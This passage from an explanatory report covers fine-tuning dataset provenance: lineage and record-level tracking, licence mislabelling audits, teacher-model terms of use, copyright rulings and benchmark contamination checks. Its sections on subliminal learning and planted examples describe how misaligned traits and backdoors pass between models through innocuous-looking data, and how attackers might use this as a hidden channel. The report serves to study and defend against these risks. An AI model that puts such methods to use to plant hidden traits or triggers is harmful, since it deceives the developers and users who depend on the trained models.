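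Another approach starts from a trained model. In *Hey, That's My Data!*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues test whether a model was trained on a given dataset by fine-tuning it on part of that dataset and measuring how its outputs change. The change is larger if the model was already trained on the data, apparently because fine-tuning restores knowledge that later training often partly overwrites. The researchers compare this change with the one produced by data known not to have been in the model's training. The method could reveal that a model was trained on an undisclosed dataset, but not which earlier datasets that dataset was built from.

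### Provenance for single records

A graph of whole datasets doesn't show where an individual record came from, so some dataset compilers add a source field to every record. One such field has a label that lists R1-Distill-SFT, then NuminaMath-CoT, then Orca-Math. With labels like this, a user can remove every record that came through one of those datasets without rebuilding the rest, provided that each later compiler has kept the field.

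*OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) describes a more systematic tool, designed for cases where a contributor asks a developer to withdraw their work. It links three lists: authors, source passages with their licences, and output records. One line of code added to the developer's program computes a fingerprint of each training record as the program writes it to disk, and links the record to its source passages. The developer can then look up any record's authors or find every record that depends on a given author.

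In a test on 10,000 records from Chinese Wikipedia, 99 depended on a contributor called HuangQQ. Without record-level tracking, a developer would have to discard all 10,000 to be sure of removing those 99, or 101 times as many as necessary. The same ratio was only 1.3 for InternetArchiveBot, an automated account that contributed to 79.5% of the records. Both ratios are for deleting the whole dataset, and they differ because the contributors differ, but the paper's abstract presents them as figures from before and after using the tool.

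Precise tracking doesn't fully separate one person's work from another's. All four contributors in this test had worked on pages with several authors, so deleting their records would also remove other people's writing. Attribution by page is also crude, because a bot that repairs links can count as an author of most pages in an encyclopedia.

Tracking slowed processing of the Wikipedia data by 1.3% to 4.0% with Hugging Face's library and by 2.1% to 19.0% with another library, Datatrove. Editing a record changes its fingerprint and breaks the link, so the tool has a repair step that looks for similar text. After Xue altered, deleted and added small portions of the test data, the repair step recovered 96% to 98% of the links.

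For existing open datasets, the limits are more important:

- A developer can't add this tracking to a dataset after the fact.
- It links final records to raw sources in a single step and leaves out the intermediate stages, which are what a lineage graph is for.
- It carries known authorship forward but can't discover it. If the upstream dataset doesn't identify its writers, neither will the downstream one.

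The records Xue describes also have no dedicated field for the teacher model, though a developer could presumably register one as an author. This matters for datasets such as the one in *teasecorpus provenance explorer*, a small public demonstration of the tool. The demonstration links 1,410 question-and-answer records about a manga series to 409 wiki pages and 23 contributors. A user can see which fans wrote the wiki page behind a record, but would also want to know what turned that page into questions and answers.

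A finished model normally contains no record of which training data shaped a given answer. *DebugLM* (2026) describes a way to keep part of this information by training the model to associate its behaviour with tags for the datasets involved. A developer has to plan this before training, and the method identifies only the datasets the developer tagged, so an undisclosed source inside one of them would remain hidden.

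### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading a dataset's records may not be enough to replace tracing their origin, even if every answer is harmless and correct. In subliminal learning, a trait passes from a teacher model to a student model through data with no visible connection to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported this in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in April 2026.

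*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on the rest without showing it the instruction about cats. In some cases, the student then names the cat as its favourite animal far more often than before.

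Harmful traits can pass in the same way. Nature Asia's *人工知能:LLMの特性はデータに含まれる隠れたシグナルをつうじてほかのモデルに漏れ出すかもしれない* (2026) reports that student models trained on number sequences from a misaligned teacher model produced harmful outputs. They did so even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations, which left nothing that a person checking the data would have objected to.

The transfer of traits from teacher to student seems to depend on small statistical patterns in the teacher's output. A teacher with a preference for cats might choose one digit slightly more often than a teacher with a preference for owls. A student built on the same base model and trained to reproduce that pattern also moves towards the trait that caused it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises work by Schrodi and colleagues on "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers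 with different traits would have chosen different tokens. Leaving those positions out of training mostly removes the effect.

#### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning results largely from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a training technique that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. A setting called the rank determines the add-on's size. In their experiments with the Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 models, the effect was usually strongest at an intermediate rank, and it disappeared under full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

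How much a model picks up its teacher's preference also depends on the opening instruction. In one test, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when training and testing used the same standard instruction ("You are Qwen…"), but in 12.9% when the test had no opening instruction.

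These results suggest that accidental transfer is less likely in many settings, but they don't rule it out. LoRA is common because it takes little compute, and developers often keep the same opening instruction in training and in use. When the researchers trained and tested with an instruction naming ChatGPT, the wolf figure reached 97.9%. Cloud and colleagues also found reliable transfer in OpenAI's models. Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether their own explanation applies to those models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

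The strength of the teacher's trait predicts transfer fairly well when student and teacher share a model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), trait strength explained 73.8% of the variation in how students ranked when the model was shared, and between 12.2% and 43.8% when the models were closely related but differed in their random starting conditions or training data order. The student may also acquire a different trait from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's preference for one colour can raise a student's preference for related colours.

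#### Different models, judges and filters

Most of the evidence comes from teachers and students built on the same model, so there is less evidence about cases such as training Llama on GPT-4's answers. Nature Asia also notes that the traits in the original study were simple, such as favourite animals and trees.

Later work reports exceptions to that boundary. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a LessWrong forum post, describes using normal-looking text to transfer positive sentiment about subjects such as Catholicism, New York City and Stalin between different model families, with some caveats. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work suggesting that transfer between models becomes possible when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. An ordinary instruction dataset covers far more subjects than a list of numbers, so this finding bears more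 directly on open datasets than the original experiment does.

A model can also influence a dataset without writing any of it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a method that scores existing preference data by how well it agrees with a teacher model with some trait, then keeps the records that agree most. The selected data could carry the trait even if people wrote every record.

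Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a related effect when a judge model scored a student's own answers during training. The student picked up the judge's hidden preference from the scores alone. They detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model from the student's. Their student produced new answers throughout training, so the result may not extend to a fixed preference dataset such as UltraFeedback.

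A dataset's card should therefore name every model used to make the dataset, including those that judged or filtered records, and give any special instructions they received. Users should be most careful when one of those models shares a base with the model they plan to train. A lineage graph won't show this by itself, because its nodes are datasets, not models. Two datasets with no common ancestor may still have the same teacher model.

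Researchers are also developing ways to detect inherited traits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes one method that searches for a prompt that would explain the teacher's outputs and another that examines how training changed the student. These methods could eventually supplement provenance information, but a user still needs the records or the trained model to apply them.

### Planted examples

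Data poisoning is when an attacker deliberately adds or alters training examples so that models trained on them behave as the attacker wants. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue, so a model with one can perform normally on benchmarks and in everyday use.

Planted examples may not look suspicious individually, and a user who reads 100 random records from a dataset of a million will probably miss a small group of them. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, researchers have shown that backdoors can also pass from teacher to student through subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues say attackers might use this as a hidden channel, though their own results suggest it would be unreliable.

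Knowing a dataset's origin helps a user judge who could have tampered with it. A dataset from a known team that generated its own answers offers fewer opportunities for tampering than an anonymous merger of twenty other datasets. Knowing the origin doesn't prove that a dataset is safe, since a reputable maker can unknowingly include a poisoned source. A user can also record the exact version of the files they inspected, so that they don't unknowingly train on files the uploader changed later.

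Lineage is most useful after someone discovers a problem. If planted examples turned up in NuminaMath-CoT, investigators could use the graph to find its 13 direct descendants and inspect those first, then the datasets built from them. They couldn't tell from the graph which descendants had copied the bad records, because each node represents a dataset name, not a particular version of its files.

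## Whether the stated licence is the real one

The licence label on a dataset's hub page may not reflect any conditions attached to the sources the dataset was built from. Some uploaders copy the label from a code repository, and others never check the terms of the datasets they used.

Copyright gives a work's author the exclusive right to copy, distribute and adapt it. A licence lets other people do some of these things, usually on conditions. People can license only what they own, and a dataset's maker often owns only part of it. Mahari and colleagues give the example of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset whose makers took paragraphs from 539 Wikipedia articles and hired crowd workers to write more than 100,000 questions about them. The makers can claim rights in the questions, but the paragraphs belong to Wikipedia's contributors.

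### What the common licences allow

| Type | Examples | What users may do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, Apache-2.0, CC BY | Use, change and share the data, including commercially | Give credit and keep the required notices |
| Share-alike | CC BY-SA | The same | Give credit and release adaptations on the same or compatible terms |
| Non-commercial | CC BY-NC | Use, change and share the data for non-commercial purposes | Give credit |
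| None stated | | Disputed | |

Some datasets have a stricter version of the non-commercial type that allows only academic use.

The MIT and Apache licences are meant for code, and lawyers don't know exactly how such terms apply to training data. Mahari and colleagues note that it's unclear whether a trained model counts as an adaptation of its training data. If it does, anyone who releases a model trained on Dolly would have to license it under Dolly's share-alike terms. If it doesn't, the share-alike condition affects only people who pass on the records themselves, edited or not. Two share-alike licences can also conflict in a merged dataset, because each can require the whole to be released on its own terms.

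Experts also disagree about datasets with no licence. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats them as fully protected, because copyright arises automatically and the owner has given nobody permission. Mahari and colleagues argue that a creator who states no licence has imposed no conditions, so developers can often treat the data as open to commercial use, depending on the country and how much risk they will accept. The first view better fits the general rule of copyright law that a missing licence doesn't grant permission. The second is more plausible where nobody needs permission, for instance because the records have no copyright owner.

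### Terms of use for teacher models

Answers collected from a teacher model are often also restricted by terms of use, which are a contract between the company that runs the model and its customers. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use the model's output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Google, Anthropic and Microsoft had similar rules in 2023 and 2024. Meta's licence for Llama 2 forbade using the model's output to improve any other large language model, but its licence for Llama 3.1 dropped that rule and instead required developers to begin the names of derived models with "Llama". A dataset card should therefore give the teacher model's version as well as its name.

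In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, collect these terms and doubt that courts would enforce most of them.

They argue first that, under current US law, a company probably has no copyright in the text its model generates, and several companies disclaim any ownership or assign it to the customer. Without copyright, the company has nothing to license, so it has to rely on a contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. If a customer posts a model's answers online and a competitor finds them and trains on them, the competitor has not agreed to that contract. Someone who downloads Alpaca is in a similar position.

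Even the customer who collected the answers might have a defence. In the United States, state law governs contracts, but the federal Copyright Act overrides state-law rights equivalent to copyright. Courts disagree about whether a contract can create such a right. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that rights under a simple two-party contract aren't equivalent to copyright, and many other courts have followed it.

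In 2022 the Second Circuit took a different view in a case brought by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius accused Google of copying its transcriptions. It couldn't sue for copyright infringement because it didn't own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms of use. The court rejected the claim because Genius was trying to control copying, which copyright law already governs. A model company suing over its model's output would be in much the same position, so the outcome might depend on which court heard the case.

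Henderson and Lemley consider rules against competitors even weaker, because courts are wary of companies that serve only people who promise not to compete. They also note that, as of late 2024, no model company had sued for damages or an injunction over a breach of such terms, and companies had only suspended accounts.

Other writers take the risk more seriously. Mahari and colleagues think that someone who collects OpenAI outputs and publishes them as a dataset could be breaching their contract with OpenAI, since publication foreseeably helps others build competing models. They add that OpenAI might try other claims against third parties, such as unfair competition or misappropriation. The law firm Reed Smith advises copyright owners that terms expressly forbidding AI training may strengthen an infringement claim, but a model company may not own the copyright in its model's outputs.

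European trade-secret law probably wouldn't help much either. The legal commentary *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude* expresses doubt that outputs available to thousands of users can count as secret. It also notes that EU law allows some reverse engineering of lawfully acquired products unless a contract restricts it.

Companies still rely on their terms. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). The accusation concerns outputs collected directly through accounts, where a contract is most likely to apply. It doesn't settle whether terms bind someone who only downloads a dataset.

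For that person, the strongest point in Henderson and Lemley's argument is never having agreed to the terms, because that point doesn't depend on how the courts resolve their disagreement over contracts and copyright. A company with its own OpenAI account is a harder case. It has agreed not to build competing models with "output from the Services", and those words don't specify that the output must be its own. The dataset's maker has the most to worry about, because they used the service to collect the answers.

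### An audit of 1,858 fine-tuning datasets

The largest check of stated licences against what creators actually wrote is the Data Provenance Initiative's audit, which Mahari and colleagues released in 2023. A version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024. The auditors, who included lawyers and machine-learning researchers, examined 44 collections containing 1,858 datasets. For each one, they followed these steps:

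1. They gathered every licence statement they could find on GitHub, Hugging Face, Papers with Code (a site that links research papers to code and data), in the dataset's paper and in the collection that included it.
2. They looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself, as distinct from the accompanying code. A Hugging Face label counted only if the creators had uploaded it themselves.
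3. They recorded the type of licence, or "unspecified" if they found none. If there were several, they recorded all of them.
4. They classified the dataset by permitted use, by whether users must give credit and by whether adaptations must have the same licence. Where licences differed, the strictest one decided.
5. They added details that a company's lawyers might want, such as the original sources and who had made the dataset.

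They then compared their findings with the labels on the hosting sites. Here are the results for Hugging Face, with the non-commercial and academic-only categories combined as "restricted":

| Auditors' finding | Datasets | Hub label: commercial | Hub label: restricted | No usable hub label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use allowed | 856 | 176 | 3 | 677 |
| Restricted | 432 | 122 | 93 | 217 |
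| No licence found | 570 | 164 | 11 | 395 |
| Total | 1,858 | 462 | 107 | 1,289 |

The most common problem was the lack of a usable licence label on Hugging Face, which affected 1,289 datasets (69%). The auditors found a licence elsewhere for 894 of these, and 677 of those licences allowed commercial use. A cautious company that relied on Hugging Face's labels would have passed over hundreds of datasets it was free to use.

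Of the 569 datasets that did have a label, 309 (54%) had one that differed from the auditors' finding, including nine that confused non-commercial with academic-only terms. In 175 of the 309 cases, the auditors had found no licence for the data, so the label was unsupported but not necessarily wrong. Among the 394 labelled datasets for which the auditors did find a licence, the hub's label differed from theirs in 134 cases (34%).

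Of those 134 errors, 122 were dangerous because the hub gave a commercial label to datasets that the auditors classified as restricted. These make up 28% of the 432 restricted datasets. Mahari and colleagues think many wrong labels came from contributors who mistook the licence on a GitHub repository's code for a licence on its data.

The paper's headline figures count missing labels as well as wrong ones. It reports that Hugging Face's labels were "too permissive" for 27% of datasets, which works out as 505 of 1,858. That count includes the 217 restricted datasets with no label. A missing label doesn't grant permission, so a careful user would investigate, whereas a false commercial label encourages the user to go ahead. Without those 217, the rate falls to 15.5%. Most of the rest are the 122 mislabelled restricted datasets and 164 datasets whose commercial label the auditors couldn't support.

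The auditors treated OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence, while acknowledging that people dispute whether the terms bind third parties. About 12% of the datasets had annotations from OpenAI's models, so some of the 122 may have permissive licences from their creators and be restricted only by OpenAI's terms. Readers who agree with Henderson and Lemley might not count those permissive labels as wrong.

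The other choice was to count every component of a collection separately, so FLAN counts 450 times and Alpaca once. Five large collections, including FLAN and xP3x, account for 1,711 of the 1,858 datasets, or 92%. The percentages therefore mostly describe older language-processing datasets that others had repackaged, and the rates for stand-alone instruction datasets could be quite different.

Companies that followed the stated terms could not use much of the newer and more varied data in the audit, largely because it came from commercial teacher models. Restricted datasets covered 3.4 kinds of task on average, compared with 1.7 for those that allowed commercial use. Model-written text appeared in 45.5% of the restricted datasets and 12.8% of the commercial ones. In 2023, 61% of new datasets had restrictions, up from an average of 20% in earlier years.

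### Labels that change on the way downstream

Since the audit, a group at Queen's University in Canada has published three studies of what happens to licences after a dataset is released. Each follows links from datasets on Hugging Face to models trained on them, and then to applications on GitHub that use those models. The studies share most of their authors and methods, so they don't independently confirm one another.

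For *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected the metadata of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models. To find applications, they searched GitHub for Python code that loaded any of about 9,100 models with more than 20 likes. Software then checked the licence labels of each linked pair against a table of compatible licences. The labels conflicted in 17.5% of dataset-to-model links and 35.5% of model-to-application links. The researchers call this licence drift. The most common conflict between datasets and models was a share-alike dataset used for a model with a permissive label.

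The rates depend heavily on the rules in the table. When the researchers applied two existing sets of rules to the same links, they got much lower figures:

| Compatibility rules | Dataset to model | Model to application |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own | 17.5% | 35.5% |
| European Commission's Licensing Assistant | 12.1% | 3.2% |
| An earlier study of models on GitHub | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Most of the 35.5% comes from AI-specific licences, which forbid uses such as surveillance. Applications under ordinary software licences usually omit those restrictions, and only the researchers' own rules fully account for that. The dataset-to-model rate matters more to someone choosing training data, and two of the three sets of rules produce fairly similar rates. All three count a permissively licensed model trained on share-alike data as a conflict only if the share-alike condition applies to the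 model, and no court has settled whether it does.

The later study of labels, from July 2026, covers 232,270 complete chains from dataset to model to application. Jewitt and colleagues call it licence laundering when data with no declared licence leads to a model or application with a definite one, or when one type of licence replaces another. One of their examples is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular model that turns sentences into numbers so that software can compare their meanings. It is labelled Apache-2.0, but of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no stated licence and three are share-alike.

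One study found that 62.3% of chains had at least one member with no declared licence. The gaps were concentrated in a few well-known datasets. The top 10% of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which an unlicensed dataset led to a model with a definite licence. If the owners of those few datasets stated clear terms, much of the uncertainty would go away.

Among chains with a licence at every stage, 15,678 began with a share-alike dataset, but only 739 of these (4.7%) ended in an application with a share-alike licence. Permissive licences persisted in 95.1% of cases.

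That contrast is less dramatic than it looks. About nine in ten of the licences that the group's 2025 study recorded on GitHub were permissive, so a chain that starts with a permissive dataset will usually end in a permissive application, whether or not anyone read the dataset's terms. Developers who put an MIT licence on their own code also aren't necessarily making a claim about the data used to train a model that the code loads. The 4.7% figure is good evidence that share-alike labels rarely reappear at the end of the chain, but weaker evidence that 95.3% of those developers broke a licence.

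Counting chains also gives popular datasets extra weight, because many models use them and many applications use those models. A single Wikipedia dataset begins 4,849 chains, nearly a third of the number of share-alike chains.

Both studies can follow only the links that developers disclose. On Hugging Face, 7.1% of models declare their training datasets, and those models may have better or worse licensing than the rest. The samples favour popular models and include image data such as ImageNet alongside text. Jewitt and colleagues also count the label "other" as no licence, although some uploaders choose it because they have written their own terms.

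### Missing licence texts

In the group's remaining study, from February 2026, Jewitt and colleagues searched the repositories of 1,015 datasets labelled MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD for the licence itself. These permissive licences require anyone who passes on the material to include the licence text and the owner's copyright notice. Only 36 datasets (3.5%) contained the full text of a licence, 30 had a copyright notice and 23 had both. Anthropic's HH-RLHF was among those without the licence text. By contrast, 91.9% of the applications at the other end of the same chains included a licence text.

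The 1,015 datasets are a small and selective group. Each had to be in a chain with a model and an application that also had permissive labels, and the application needed at least one GitHub star. The licence search seems reliable. The software looked only at files with likely names, such as LICENSE and README, but when the researchers scanned every file in 345 dataset repositories, they found only five where this method had missed all the licences.

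The finding that most datasets lack a licence file is solid, but its legal importance is less clear. Jewitt and colleagues call this omission "permissive washing" and argue that without the licence text and notices, reuse may fall outside the licence, leaving the work under ordinary copyright. They note that they aren't lawyers.

The MIT licence's requirement to keep the copyright and permission notices applies to someone who received the work under the licence and passes it on. An owner who uploads their own data isn't bound by the conditions they set for others. If that owner writes "license: mit" in the header of a public page, they have identified a standard text that anyone can look up, and a court would probably treat this as permission. US copyright law requires a signed document to transfer ownership or grant an exclusive licence, but not to grant the non-exclusive permission that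 an MIT licence gives.

The court decisions that the Queen's group cites are consistent with this reading. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a case against a company that had reused someone else's code without the required notices, a US appeals court held that the conditions of an open-source licence are enforceable under copyright law. A Milan court ruled in 2023 that commercial distribution in breach of a BSD licence's conditions was infringement. These decisions put the risk on people who ignore a licence's conditions, and neither seems to support the idea that a missing file cancels the permission an owner meant to give.

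A missing licence file is more serious when the uploader isn't the owner. Someone who merges ten MIT-licensed datasets and leaves out all the notices has broken ten licences. Users who want to republish the merged data can add the standard MIT text themselves, but they may not know whose names belong in the copyright lines. A company that trains a model privately and never shares the records has less reason to worry about the missing notices.

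### Why the percentages seem to disagree

Two figures in the Queen's papers appear to contradict each other. According to one paper, 53.5% of Hugging Face datasets have an MIT or Apache-2.0 label. According to another, 74.7% have no recognisable licence tag. Both papers cite a 2025 study by Stalnaker and colleagues as the source.

The figures can't both be shares of all datasets, since they add up to more than 100%. The 53.5% is probably a share of only the datasets that have a licence label. Jewitt and colleagues' own data from April 2025 fits this, with about 90,000 licence labels for 364,917 datasets, or roughly one for every four. If a quarter of datasets have a label and just over half of those labels are MIT or Apache-2.0, about 14% of all datasets have one of these two licences.

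| Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|
| 69% have no usable label | 1,858 fine-tuning datasets, audited in 2023 |
| 74.7% have no recognisable tag | All datasets on Hugging Face |
| 53.5% have an MIT or Apache-2.0 label | Probably datasets on Hugging Face that have a label |
| 96.5% lack the licence text | 1,015 datasets with permissive labels in traceable chains |

The first two figures agree quite well, though one covers well-known fine-tuning data and the other the whole Hugging Face hub. The last figure should not be quoted as a share of all datasets on the hub.

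### Tracing licence terms with software

The Queen's studies cover what happens downstream of datasets, but users choosing a dataset need to know the terms of everything that went into it. *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that LG AI Research built to find those terms. It traces sources much as the lineage software described earlier does, but it also includes AI models, software tools and websites, so GPT-4 appears in its graph as a dependency with its own terms.

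The system then gives each item a score from 1 (high risk) to 5 (low risk) on criteria such as the right to modify the data, the presence of personal information and known disputes. The weighted sum of these scores determines the item's own risk class. To judge a dataset together with its history, the system takes the lowest score on each criterion anywhere in the graph:

R = Σ w_c · min R_c(d)

Here w_c is the weight of criterion c, R_c(d) is the score of item d on that criterion, and the minimum is over the dataset and everything upstream of it. A dataset that scores 5 on its own for permission to modify gets a 1 on that criterion if anything upstream of it scores 1.

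UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with ratings by GPT-4, has an MIT licence label. The system rates it as low-risk and fit for commercial use when considering the dataset alone, but puts it in the worst class, fit for neither commercial nor internal use, once its history is included. This is because its sources include GPT-4 and web pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web.

Kim and colleagues ran the system on the 3,000 most downloaded datasets on Hugging Face in September 2024 and 612 from the Data Provenance Initiative's collection. Including everything upstream, they examined 17,429 items and found licence terms for fewer than half. Of 2,852 datasets whose own terms allowed commercial use, only 605 (21%) still qualified after the system traced their dependencies. The 2,852 appear to include only datasets with at least one known dependency, so the 21% leaves out datasets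 made from scratch.

The 21% is best understood as the share that would satisfy a very cautious lawyer. The minimum rule does not account for how much of a source was used or how thoroughly it was rewritten. The system rates unspecified web data as the highest risk and treats a teacher model's terms as a risk to everyone downstream. If Henderson and Lemley are right about third parties, many datasets that failed because of a teacher model are safer than their ratings suggest.

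The tracing itself performed well in a test. Five legal experts pooled their answers to produce reference lists of dependencies and licence terms for 216 popular datasets. The researchers compared these with lists produced by the software and by lawyers working alone. They scored each list by dividing the number of items it shared with the reference list by the total number of distinct items across the two.

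| | Software | Lawyers working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap on dependencies | 81% | 64% |
| Overlap on licence terms | 96% | 88% |
| Time per dataset | 53 seconds | 40 minutes |
| Cost per dataset | $0.29 | $207 |

The test doesn't quite support Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the lawyers overlooked more than 35% of dependencies. Listing a source that doesn't belong also lowers the overlap, so some of the lawyers' errors may have been additions. The software itself scored 81%, so it may have missed a source in many graphs, and under the minimum rule one missed source can change the result. LG AI Research's *About NEXUS*, which describes the public database of results, states that licensed attorneys check the findings but that the company can't guarantee their accuracy.

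For a single dataset, a user can do a rough version of this by hand by checking whether the creator set the hub label and whether the label refers to the data or to code, then looking up the licence of each direct source and the terms of each teacher model. This would be enough to find the GPT-4 ratings in UltraFeedback. It's also worth saving a copy of the terms, because developers sometimes revise a licence after release, as Mahari and colleagues note.

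### Takedowns and court rulings

A false licence can stay on a dataset until the real owner objects. Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT licence that nobody had the right to grant. Jewitt and colleagues recount that a Danish group representing copyright owners forced its withdrawal in 2023. By then, several companies had trained models on it. Books3 was pretraining data, but the same thing could happen to a fine-tuning dataset. A takedown stops new downloads from one address, but it doesn't remove existing copies or later datasets that include the same records.

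The books also led to the largest payment so far, a $1.5 billion settlement by Anthropic that the court gave final approval in July 2026. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup had ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, an exception in US law that allows some copying without permission, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. He added that buying a book later wouldn't excuse having first stolen it, Fortune (2025) reports.

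US courts haven't settled whether training on copyrighted text is generally fair use. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another San Francisco judge, Vince Chhabria, sided with Meta in a similar case but cautioned that training would not qualify "in many circumstances", according to PYMNTS. In 2025, a federal court in Delaware rejected a fair-use defence from the legal AI company ROSS Intelligence. Jewitt and colleagues note that ROSS's product arguably competed in a market related to its training material.

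Those cases were about text that people had written for readers. Mahari and colleagues expect fair use to be a weaker defence for fine-tuning datasets, because courts consider whether the new use has a different purpose from the original, and people create instruction datasets to train models. A company that trained on such a dataset against its licence would be using it for its intended purpose without permission. This reasoning applies most clearly to datasets like Dolly, where people wrote the answers and their employer can claim copyright. In a dataset like Alpaca, a model wrote nearly all the records and there may be no copyright to infringe, so the main legal question is whether OpenAI's terms bind the user.

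## Benchmark questions inside training data

Records that contain benchmark questions may be accurate, well documented and properly licensed, so a user has to look for them specifically.

### How the questions get in

Sometimes a dataset's makers add them on purpose, as the makers of several mathematics datasets did with Omni-MATH, the benchmark of olympiad-level problems.

Chat logs can bring test questions into training data without anyone deciding to include them. People paste benchmark questions into chatbots, presumably to see how well the chatbots do, and the logs later become training data. The Allen Institute's *Tulu 3* paper (2024) reports that LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large log of chatbot conversations, overlapped with 46.5% of the prompts in AlpacaEval and 17.7% of the programming problems in HumanEval.

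Contamination also passes downstream. The makers of Caco-1.3M, a large reasoning dataset, didn't use Omni-MATH themselves, but they used two datasets that contained it.

Finally, a teacher model may have been trained on a benchmark and reproduce its questions, either verbatim or reworded. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports reworded versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems (12.8%) in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming records generated by an OpenAI model. One of these problems is to sum the numbers from 1 to n. This exercise is so common that the teacher could have produced it without training on HumanEval, but training on it prepares a model for the benchmark problem either way.

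### Comparing runs of words

The usual check looks for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens, that a test question and a training record have in common. *MixtureVitae* (2025), the paper on an open training dataset, describes a typical procedure:

1. Convert all the text to lower case, standardise the characters and drop very common words.
2. Cut every test question into overlapping runs of 13 tokens.
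3. Discard runs that are only boilerplate, such as exam instructions, and runs that also occur in the benchmark's official training questions.
4. Search the training data for the runs that remain.

Some developers treat a single run of tokens shared by a test question and a training record as contamination. The Tülu 3 team used a less strict rule. They counted a token in the test question as matched if it was part of an eight-token run that also occurred in the training record, and they flagged the pair if more than half of the question's tokens matched.

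Here is an invented test question to try this on, counting each word or number as one token:

*A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each. She sells 70 rolls before noon and gives 6 to a neighbour. How many rolls does she have left?*

The answer is 20. The question has 28 words, and therefore 21 overlapping runs of eight. Now suppose that someone rewords it for a training dataset:

*Each of a baker's 12 trays holds 8 rolls. By midday customers have bought 70, and a neighbour has taken 6 for free. What number of rolls remains?*

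The two versions have the same arithmetic and answer, but they share no more than two words in a row. The table compares this with smaller changes.

| Training record | Longest shared run | Test words matched | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 28 words | 28 of 28 | Yes |
| 70 changed to 64 | 16 words | 27 of 28 | Yes |
| All four numbers changed | 10 words | 10 of 28 | No |
| Reworded | 2 words | 0 of 28 | No |

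A rule that flags any shared run of 13 words would give the same four verdicts. Real rewordings are just as easy to miss. In a pair that Yang and colleagues give from GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems, the longest shared run is four words ("muffins for her friends").

The third row is a borderline case. The Tülu 3 team valued n-gram matching partly because it caught problems that differed only in their numbers, but whether it catches them depends on how many numbers there are and how closely they are spaced. Yang and colleagues leave open whether such variants should count as contamination.

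The length of the run also matters. The MATH benchmark question "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" has only nine words, so a check for 13-word runs would miss even an exact copy. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) concludes that a reasonable run length depends on how long the benchmark's texts are.

Searching for shorter runs of matching tokens produces more false alarms. Two unrelated algebra questions can match because both offer the options "True, True", "False, False" and so on. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a very large preference dataset, first removed records that shared a 13-token run with a benchmark prompt. It then searched again with runs as short as five tokens and had a language model review the new matches. The model judged all of them to be false alarms. *DataComp-LM* (2024) attributes the difficulty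 of finding one rule for all benchmarks to their varied formats and to disagreement over what counts as contamination.

Checks can also fail because of flaws in the software. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an n-gram tool built for an intermediate stage of training. Its first version missed one reading-comprehension benchmark because of a preprocessing fault and mishandled another because that benchmark pairs short questions with long passages. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, examined the same project's open data for a later stage. They found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team has since fixed this. A dataset card's claim that the data was "decontaminated" is therefore most useful if it specifies the method, the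 benchmarks and the files.

### Comparing meanings

N-gram matching misses reworded test questions, so some developers compare meanings instead. They represent each text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure how similar the embeddings are. They flag a record as a possible match if its similarity to a test question exceeds a chosen threshold.

Choosing that threshold is the hard part. Yang and colleagues found that a similarity threshold of 0.8 might work for abstract algebra questions but would miss reworded sociology questions. A threshold of 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions, because questions in that subject resemble one another. The Tülu 3 team tried embeddings but went back to n-grams because they found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a question on a similar topic. Their toolkit still offers both methods, and *Optimsyn* (2026), which describes a system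 for generating training data, uses both.

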